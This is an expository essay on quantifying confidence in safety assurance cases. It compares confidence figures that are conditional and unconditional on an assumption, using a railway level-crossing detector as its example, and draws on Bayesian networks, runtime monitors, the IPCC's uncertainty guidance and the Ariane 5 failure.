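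The same approach can work in Subjective Logic, because an opinion corresponds to a distribution over possible values of an unknown probability. Suppose a claim needs a new sensor to work on two separate occasions, and nobody has any evidence about its reliability. The reliability is the same on both occasions, so the probability that the sensor works both times is the average of the reliability squared. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, that average is one third. Multiplying two vacuous opinions with a base rate of one half gives only 0.25. The difference of 0.083 is the variance of the reliability, which is its covariance with itself. After eight successes and no failures, the difference is much smaller. Multiplication gives 0.810, and the correct figure is 0.818.

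Covariances between pairs of claims don't always determine the probability that three or more claims are all true. Toss two fair coins and consider the claims "the first is heads", "the second is heads" and "the coins match". Each pair of claims is independent, so all the covariances are zero. Multiplying the three probabilities gives one in eight, but all three claims are true whenever both coins land heads, which has probability one in four. A program therefore has to work out new covariances whenever it combines claims, and 100 claims have 4,950 pairs.

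Jøsang and his co-authors use a stricter rule for networks in which people pass on opinions about each other. They allow each link between two people to appear only once in a calculation. A buyer who hears two reports through one friend has to combine the reports first and then discount the result once for her doubts about the friend. If the network cannot be arranged this way, they leave out some of the paths, which prevents double counting but discards evidence.

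### How long the calculation takes

With k open assumptions, a claim may need a separate confidence figure for each of the 2^k combinations of true and false assumptions. That is 1,024 figures for 10 assumptions and about a million for 20.

The number of assumptions an assessor must track at once matters more than the total. Suppose a goal depends on a row of 20 claims, and each claim shares one assumption with the next. The 19 shared assumptions have 524,288 combinations of true and false. But an assessor who works along the row can average over each assumption once she has included both claims that use it, so she never has to consider more than four combinations at once. If all 20 claims shared all 19 assumptions, she could not average over any of them until she had included the last claim.

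The order of elimination can also change the amount of work. In one of Dechter's examples, a network with six variables needs tables covering at most two variables in one order and at most three in the reverse order. Zhang and Poole note that finding the best order is itself hard, so programs rely on rules of thumb. They also cite Cooper's 1990 proof that exact calculation in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg found the same obstacle in fault trees.

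Large networks can still be manageable. Zhang and Poole tested their method on two medical networks with 364 and 421 variables. An earlier method ran out of memory on both. Their method takes advantage of the many causes in these networks that contribute independently to their effects, and it answered almost all randomly chosen questions involving up to 20 observations. An assurance argument of similar size with only a few shared assumptions would probably be easier. Finding out which assumptions the claims share is likely to take longer than the calculation.

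### Whether a program can build the network

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no program can derive a suitable Bayesian network from an assurance argument, because "it requires a creative act". Their example argument about software testing has separate branches for the specification and the test oracle. But the network they built by hand has an arrow between the two, because engineers derive the oracle from the specification.

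A method by Denney, Pai and Habli automatically builds a Bayesian network by drawing an arrow from each claim to its parent, which reproduces the shape of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise it for adding the complexity of Bayesian networks without their main benefit, which is to model how claims depend on each other.

Building a network by hand can introduce errors of its own. In Bloomfield and Rushby's table of test results, incorrect software passes 5% of the time if the oracle is correct and 30% of the time if it is faulty. They report an overall pass rate of 33% for incorrect software, but that rate must lie between 5% and 30%, and their stated inputs give about 14%. The numbers are only illustrative, but this error occurred in a network with four main variables, and a real one could have hundreds.

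Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) give rules in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* for turning a GSN diagram into a Bayesian network. Each goal, strategy, assumption and item of evidence becomes a variable. A conclusion gets a probability of one if all its premises and the reasoning step hold, and zero otherwise, so the result is a lower limit. They built their example by hand but say a tool could apply the rules automatically.

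The method of Nešić and colleagues fixes each assumption as true instead of averaging over assumptions. It also treats the premises of an argument as independent once the evidence is known. They justify this by noting that most published safety arguments and standards do the same, but common practice is not evidence that the premises are independent for a particular system. When they extended an example from two hazards to 20, the lower limit fell from 0.81 to 0.56. If the doubts about those hazards had a common source, such as a fault in one verification tool, the correct figure would be higher.

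A program can copy the connections an author has drawn. In the level crossing diagram, arrows run from both G1 and G2 to the same oval, so a program could connect both goals to one variable for A and give it a probability of 0.9. The diagram doesn't show that the test team relied on the weather survey, so someone who knows how the team worked has to add the link between A and B. It makes sense for the program to draw the first version of the network and for people to look for missing links.

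### How much work it takes people

A full probability table for a claim with ten supporting claims has 1,024 rows, one for each combination of true and false. Hobbs and Lloyd's method avoids this by assuming that each supporting claim contributes separately. The assessor then makes only 12 choices: a weight for each of the ten claims, a rule for combining them, and an allowance for doubt that the claims don't explain.

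In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated the effort of applying this method and two others. One uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability. The other is their own method, Certus, which lets assessors write rules using verbal levels of belief. Their estimates are for an argument with about 350 elements, which is close to the average of 370 elements in six published cases.

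| Method | Decisions in the worst case | Decisions in the average case | Hours in the average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

For the average case, Diemert and Weber assume that software supplies default settings for four in five reasoning steps. They allow five minutes to judge each item of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a reasoning step. They chose these times by intuition and describe the results as rough illustrations. For the Bayesian network, judging evidence takes about 11 of the 14 hours.

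In this model, the work grows in proportion to the size of the argument. When the number of elements roughly triples, from 207 to 615, so does the average number of decisions for the Bayesian network. But Diemert and Weber model the argument as a tree in which no element has two parents, so their estimates leave out the work of finding shared assumptions and evidence.

The argument with about 350 elements has 132 items of evidence, which form 8,646 pairs. Checking whether each pair shares a source would take 72 hours at 30 seconds a pair, and doubling the number of items would roughly quadruple the time. If the writers instead listed the assumptions behind each claim as they wrote it, and there are 20 in all, a reviewer has only 190 pairs of assumptions to check for links. That would take about an hour and a half at the same rate, but would miss any link through an assumption that nobody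 had listed.

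## Which form to report: the arguments and their premises

Few managers will read a full record of where an argument uses each assumption, so somebody has to choose a figure for the summary page. For G1, the claim that the level-crossing detector misses few enough obstacles, the figure could be 0.95 with the condition "if A holds" or 0.855 without it. If the railway accepts only claims with a confidence of at least 0.9, G1 passes on the first figure and fails on the second.

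### The case for an unconditional number

The argument for reporting 0.855 has three steps:

1. The railway's decision depends on how likely the detector is to be adequate at this crossing, all things considered.
2. The test data may not represent the crossing, and that possibility lowers the probability.
3. The figure that the railway compares with its threshold must therefore include the doubt about A.

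For the first step, Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula like the one Ord and colleagues used for catastrophes. It averages the risk if the argument is correct and the risk if it is not, weighted by confidence in the argument. Suppose the railway expects one serious accident in 1,000 years if the argument for G1 is correct, and one in 20 years if it is not. With the conditional confidence of 0.95, the risk is about one accident in 290 years. With the unconditional confidence of 0.855, it is about one in 120. A manager who uses the conditional figure would expect fewer than half as many accidents as she should.

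Some decisions can be made without knowing the overall risk. Suppose two suppliers tested their detectors on the same recordings, and the tests give confidence of 0.95 in the first detector and 0.93 in the second if A holds, but support neither if A fails. A railway that has to buy one of them should prefer the first, whatever the probability of A.

The second step is sound, but the size of the reduction depends on confidence in G1 if A fails. If we use the engineers' estimate of 0.58 instead of zero, the figure is 0.913 and the detector passes. So G1 fails the threshold partly because of the cautious convention of using zero, and a manager should know this before she rejects the detector.

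The third step also assumes that whoever chose 0.9 meant it for unconditional figures. If a regulator took the threshold from earlier cases whose figures were conditional on their assumptions, an unconditional figure has to pass a stricter test than those cases did. Graydon and Holloway found that few of the papers behind the twelve methods they reviewed explain how to use the final number in a decision.

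### Whether anyone can judge the probability of A

An unconditional figure needs a value for P(A), and some risk researchers doubt that such values mean much. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) question whether probabilities for rare catastrophes can properly reflect poor knowledge, and they mention ranges and qualitative methods as alternatives. Aven also holds that an assessor can always assign a subjective probability. These positions are compatible, because an assessor can assign a probability even when little knowledge supports it.

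An experiment by Cyra and Górski, which Graydon and Holloway describe, gives some idea of how consistent such judgements are. Thirty-one master's students judged the conclusions of short arguments on a five-point scale. When a student judged the same conclusion twice from the same premises, the answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument. If the points were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, that difference would be 15 to 25 percentage points. Experienced assessors may be more consistent, but the difference between a P(A) of 0.90 and one of 0.92 still deserves little weight.

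The railway may not need such precision. If confidence in G1 is zero when A is false, G1 reaches 0.9 only if P(A) is at least 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.947. An assessor who can say only that P(A) is between 0.7 and 0.93 can therefore fail the detector, because the whole range is too low. If she puts P(A) between 0.9 and 0.98, confidence in G1 is between 0.855 and 0.931, which could be above or below 0.9, so the railway needs to find out more about the crossing.

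The decision still depends on P(A) even if people refuse to estimate it. Under the same cautious convention, a manager who approves the detector because of the 0.95 figure is acting as though P(A) were at least 0.947, without having had to defend that number.

### Operating only while A appears to hold

The argument for 0.855 treats the decision as a choice between installing the detector and not installing it. The railway could also install it with the monitor described earlier, which hands control to a signaller when the crossing no longer resembles the recordings.

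That monitor raises no alarm in 920 of 1,000 projects, and the detector is adequate in 855 of those, so confidence in G1 while there is no alarm is about 0.929, which passes. A monitor that caught only half the failures of A, instead of 80%, would just pass, because 855 / 950 is exactly 0.9.

The figure of 0.929 is conditional on the absence of an alarm, which staff can check. It averages over whether A has failed without setting off the alarm. "Operate if A holds" would not work as an operating rule, because nobody at the crossing can observe A directly. The assessor should condition on what somebody will check before acting and average over the rest.

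Under this option, a signaller has to take over in the other 80 projects. Signallers make mistakes too, so the railway has to add the risk from those periods before it compares the options.

### Parts that other people can check and reuse

The argument for conditional claims is that people other than the author can audit, reuse and update them. The test engineers know most about the 0.95, while the staff who look after the crossing know most about A. Reporting the two figures separately lets each group check the one it understands. A reviewer who sees only 0.855 and thinks it too high can't tell whether he disagrees with the engineers about the test or with the staff about the crossing.

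The difference is clearer when the argument is reused. Suppose the railway wants the same detector at a second crossing, where the assessor gives A a probability of only 0.5. With the separate figures, she can calculate 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. If she has only 0.855, she can't revise it, because she can't tell from it how much the claim depended on A or how probable A was at the first crossing. Confidence should stay near 0.855 if the claim barely depended on A, but fall to about 0.43 if A was certain at the first crossing and the claim has no support without it.

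This argument itself assumes that the 0.95 still holds at the second crossing. It does if the remaining 5% of doubt comes from the limited number of recordings, which hasn't changed. It may not if trains run faster there, because "few enough obstacles" then means a stricter limit. The engineers' 0.58 is even less likely to carry over, because they based it on a low camera and heavy snow, and the new site may have a lot of fog instead.

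An engineer who has the parts can always recalculate the unconditional figure, so the argument supports keeping the parts on file alongside that figure. It gives no reason to withhold the figure itself.

### Confidence that changes in service

Confidence can also change at a single site. Herd, Heinemann and their co-authors devised a way to update confidence while a system runs, and tried the method on their traffic-cone detector in a driving simulator.

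A safety performance indicator is a measurement attached to a claim, with a threshold that signals trouble. For the cone detector, a video frame violates the indicator if the detector misses at least half the cones within a set distance. The monitor collects frames in groups of ten and turns each group into an opinion. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If two of the ten frames violate the indicator, belief is 0.67 and disbelief is 0.17.

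The program first adds the group's counts to the existing evidence for the claim. This step alone could lower belief very slowly. Adding ten violations to the raw test results for 2,440 cones would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.952. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a second step, which moves belief directly to disbelief whenever a group contains violations.

In a simulated run with violations, belief in the claim dropped quickly and then recovered slowly. In a run without violations, uncertainty shrank and belief rose. A short run at night produced too little evidence to support or reject the claim.

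The rule uses each violation twice, once as a count and once as a penalty. Herd and Heinemann call the method deliberately non-Bayesian, because they value a fast reaction above an exact probability. That is reasonable for an alarm, but the result no longer measures how likely the claim is to be true, so a manager shouldn't compare it with a threshold meant for probabilities. Elsewhere, Herd and Heinemann do warn about double counting when early-warning signs and accident records both bear on one claim, and they recommend giving each its own subclaim.

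The monitor could count missed cones because the simulator lists every cone's position. No such list exists on a real road, so engineers would also need another way to find what the detector missed, such as a second sensor.

Updating of this kind requires figures for the individual claims, because the monitor's evidence concerns one claim low in the argument and could not be entered in a file that contained only the top figure. With the individual figures, a fleet operator could add human supervision when disbelief in that claim passes a limit, and an auditor could later see which claim had changed and why.

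### The knowledge behind a number

In *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Aven writes a probability as P(A|K), where K is the assessor's background knowledge. By that standard, 0.855 is also conditional. Averaging removed its dependence on one named assumption, but it still depends on everything else the assessor took for granted.

Aven wants the strength of the background knowledge, K, reported along with the probability. In his example, food is safe if the probabilities of harmful events are small enough and the knowledge behind those probabilities is strong enough. The reason, given in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, is that background knowledge can hide uncertainties. Hafver and colleagues adapted their criteria for strong knowledge from this line of work, where the criteria also include broad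 agreement among experts and models known to predict well.

Suppose one assessor gives A a probability of 0.9 after comparing the recordings with a year of images from the crossing, and another gives 0.9 after a short telephone call. Both report 0.855 for G1. The first figure is unlikely to change much, but a single site visit could change the second a great deal. If the railway has time to spare, paying for a visit makes sense only in the second case.

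A label for the strength of knowledge can lead to double counting. Suppose the second assessor would have said 0.97 if she had known the crossing better, but said 0.9 because she didn't. If her manager sees "weak knowledge" beside the figure and demands an extra safety margin, the same ignorance counts against the detector twice. The label is more useful as a guide to what to investigate next.

Climate scientists have faced a similar choice. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) advised the writers of the United Nations climate panel's reports that when one finding depends on another, they should evaluate and report its certainty separately from the certainty of its cause. Mastrandrea and colleagues thought this especially suitable when the consequence would be severe and is nearly certain to follow from the cause,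 even if the cause is doubtful.

Suppose a sea wall has a 10% chance of failing, and its failure would almost certainly flood the city, with a probability of 0.99. If nothing else can flood the city, the unconditional probability of a flood is about 0.10, which is on the border between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" on the panel's scale. A mayor who reads only that rating learns nothing about the wall, which is the one thing she could repair.

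When a report states the two findings separately, readers have to combine them, which is difficult when the probabilities are given in words. "Likely" on the same scale means a probability of at least 66%. If a cause is likely, and its effect is likely given the cause, the chance that both occur could be as low as 0.66 × 0.66, or about 44%, which is "about as likely as not" on that scale. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that the panel's levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", should not be interpreted as probabilities, so readers can't multiply them. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that authors applied the scheme inconsistently in the panel's fifth report and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

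Mastrandrea and colleagues say that writers who can give only an order of magnitude should also evaluate confidence in the assumptions to which the result is particularly sensitive, but not in every assumption.

### Whether readers keep the condition in mind

A conditional figure is safe only if the people who use it remember the condition. Research on how people make predictions gives some reason to doubt that they will.

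Suppose a half-covered object on a desk is either a pen or a pencil. Either will do for writing a note, but only the pen will do for signing a contract. *Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction* uses this example to explain that an accurate prediction has to take both possibilities into account. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross tested whether people do this. In their best-known experiments, people looked at shapes drawn by several children, decided which child had probably drawn a new shape, and predicted another of its features. Most based the prediction only on the drawings of the most likely child.

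A manager who reasoned this way about the crossing would think that A probably holds, then use 0.95 as if it certainly did. If P(A) were 0.9, her figure would be 0.095 too high. If P(A) were 0.6, she would still use 0.95, although the correct figure would be 0.57.

*Decision making under uncertain categorization* followed this up with choices between options. In the first experiment, 56% of people chose the option that made sense only if they had weighed two categories. But 24% also chose it when the category was hardly in doubt and the choice was inappropriate, apparently because they averaged whatever numbers they saw. Subtracting the 24% from the 56% suggests that about 32% really weighed both categories. The same subtraction gave 37% in the second experiment, and the overall estimate was 25% to 40%.

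The experiments suggest that a reader who notices the words "if A holds" may still fail to adjust for them. They don't measure how often readers overlook those words, because none of the participants was shown a printed condition.

A condition can also be lost before anyone reads it. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software in the guidance system, which engineers had reused from Ariane 4 almost unchanged.

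The software had to convert several measurements into whole numbers, and a conversion would fail if the measurement was too large. Engineers had found seven variables at risk but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of those three was related to horizontal velocity. The reasoning held for it on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. The number became too large to convert, and the backup computer shut down. The active computer ran the same software and shut down 0.05 seconds later.

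The claim "this conversion cannot fail" was sound given the flight path of Ariane 4, but people relied on it without that condition. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of the guidance system's specification, and nobody tested the system against it. The part of the software that failed had no use on Ariane 5, and the engineers had kept it only for commonality with Ariane 4.

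The board concluded that a written statement of the system's operating limits would have helped reveal the mismatch. It recommended explicitly telling reviewers about all restrictions on the use of such equipment, and giving the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code itself.

Both sides can cite this accident. It gives a reason to distrust conditional claims, because it shows what can happen when one is reused without its condition. But an unconditional figure for Ariane 4 would have been just as wrong on Ariane 5, and it would not have shown which flight path it assumed. The board also warned against assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. The accident is best read as a case for writing the condition beside the claim, whichever figure appears on the first page. One case can't show how often conditions are lost this way.

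### Whether the numbers deserve trust

Both forms are worth reporting only if the numbers are meaningful. Graydon and Holloway tried to get an implausible result from each of the twelve methods they reviewed, usually by altering the inventors' own example, and succeeded for nine. Of the other three methods, two had no example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and one had an unsuitable example.

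Their best-known case concerns a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues for the argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated its hazards. The argument works only if the list of hazards is complete.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence in safety |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% (the original example) | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

Graydon and Holloway find it implausible that someone who completely distrusts the list would still be 86% confident in the system. The cause is the missing term. The law of total probability gives exactly these results if confidence in safety is 90% with a complete list and 86.4% with an incomplete one. Zhao and colleagues had themselves called the table that produces this small difference "very arbitrary".

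Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would reject the last case before any calculation, because an assessor must first judge every side-claim true. For the other two cases, multiplying by confidence in the side-claim gives 89.9% and 76.5%, which they consider appropriate. They misquote the lowest side-claim confidence as 0.01%, which would give a product of 0.009%. The correct figure of 0.1% would give 0.09%.

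Neither calculation is convincing at the bottom of the scale. In Zhao and colleagues' network, an incomplete list of hazards barely reduces confidence that the system is safe, while in the product it reduces that confidence to almost nothing. Engineers who have eliminated every hazard they know of have some reason to think the system safe, even if they suspect they missed one. A believable figure is somewhere between 0.09% and 86%, and finding it requires estimating how dangerous the missing hazards are likely to be.

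Graydon and Holloway found two other faults that affect several methods. One method, which scores claims from −2 to 2, gave a safety claim 1.85 even though the only evidence about one of ten hazards was an engineer's opinion that the hazard probably wasn't under control. When Graydon and Holloway merged the other nine hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 1.25.

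Bloomfield and Rushby have an answer to each. The logical check would find the weak claim before averaging it with the good ones could obscure it. A sensible argument divides naturally, so splitting one test campaign into ten smaller ones would also lower confidence in each part. The second answer works for test campaigns but less well for hazards, since a proof about nine hazards may be just as convincing for each one separately. The first relies heavily on the logical check. With 19 claims at 0.95 and one at 0.05, the plain average is 0.905, which passes a threshold of 0.9 unless somebody has already rejected the bad claim.

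Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody has shown these methods to be reliable enough for deciding whether to put a critical system into service. They suggest testing whether different people get similar results from the same argument, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. This criticism applies to both the 0.95 and the 0.855, but more strongly to the 0.855, because it needs two further inputs, P(A) and confidence without A, for which there is rarely any data.

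People who write assurance cases for a living are also mostly sceptical of quantitative methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 of them. All had used some form of review, 12 had used a systematic search for objections and nine had used checklists. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system. Thirteen had a negative opinion of such methods and one had a positive one.

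Some doubted the results, and some thought that a number without a sound basis was worse than no number, because other people would believe it. One imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident that a system would do no harm, and then having to explain the mathematics. Ten mentioned that results are hard to interpret. If a calculation gives 0.82, nobody knows whether that is high enough, or whether more work to raise it to 0.87 would make a difference.

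Most of the participants were giving opinions about methods they had never applied to a real system. Of the 13 with a negative view, 11 knew of quantitative methods but hadn't applied them, and neither of the two participants who had applied them was clearly negative. The interviewers also found the participants through their own professional contacts. In an earlier survey that Graydon and Holloway describe, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that one quantitative method would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. The experts had just watched a presentation of the method, which may have made their answers more positive.

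The interviews also show that confidence is used more often for communication than for go-or-no-go decisions. Fourteen of the 19 interviewees used the results of some assessment to communicate with managers, customers or others with an interest in the system, while six used them to support a decision to deploy it. For communication, the assumption and the reason for doubting it may matter more than either number.

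### Reporting both

The railway can report both 0.95 and 0.855, with enough detail to derive one from the other. The entry for G1 could look like this.

| Item | Entry for G1 |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector misses few enough obstacles at this crossing, with the permitted miss rate and the definition of an obstacle |
| Confidence if A holds | 0.95, from the test report |
| Assumption A | The test data represent the conditions of use |
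| Probability of A | 0.9, with the assessor's name and the date |
| Knowledge behind that figure | One site survey; no images from winter |
| Confidence if A fails | 0 by convention; the engineers' estimate is 0.58 |
| Overall confidence | 0.855, or 0.913 with the engineers' estimate |
| Other claims that use A | G2, so average over A only where G1 and G2 join |
| Check during operation | Monitor compares live images with the recordings; confidence is 0.929 while there is no alarm |

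A manager deciding whether to install the detector without a monitor would use the overall confidence, and could see that the result depends on the convention for the case where A fails. An engineer at another crossing would take the 0.95 and supply a new probability for A. A colleague who wanted to combine G1 with G2 would know not to multiply 0.855 by 0.855.

Reporting two figures makes it easier for people to choose the one they like. A supplier will probably quote 0.95 in its brochure, and a hurried reader may copy it from the table without the row beneath. Putting the overall figure first reduces this risk: "We are 85.5% confident that the detector misses few enough obstacles. If we knew that the test data represented the crossing, we would be 95% confident." People can't easily quote the second sentence without its condition, because the condition comes first.

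An assessor can't include a table like this for every assumption in an argument that has 20 of them. She can decide which to list by calculating how much each one lowers the result. This is P(not A) multiplied by the difference between confidence with the assumption and without it. For A, it is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, which is enough to decide whether G1 passes. An assumption with a probability of 0.99 that changes confidence by only 0.2 lowers the result by 0.002, so she can average over it and leave it out of the summary. She should still list it if several claims share it, or if somebody may reuse the claim where the assumption is less likely to hold. For example, the assumption about horizontal velocity would have looked too safe to mention on Ariane 4.
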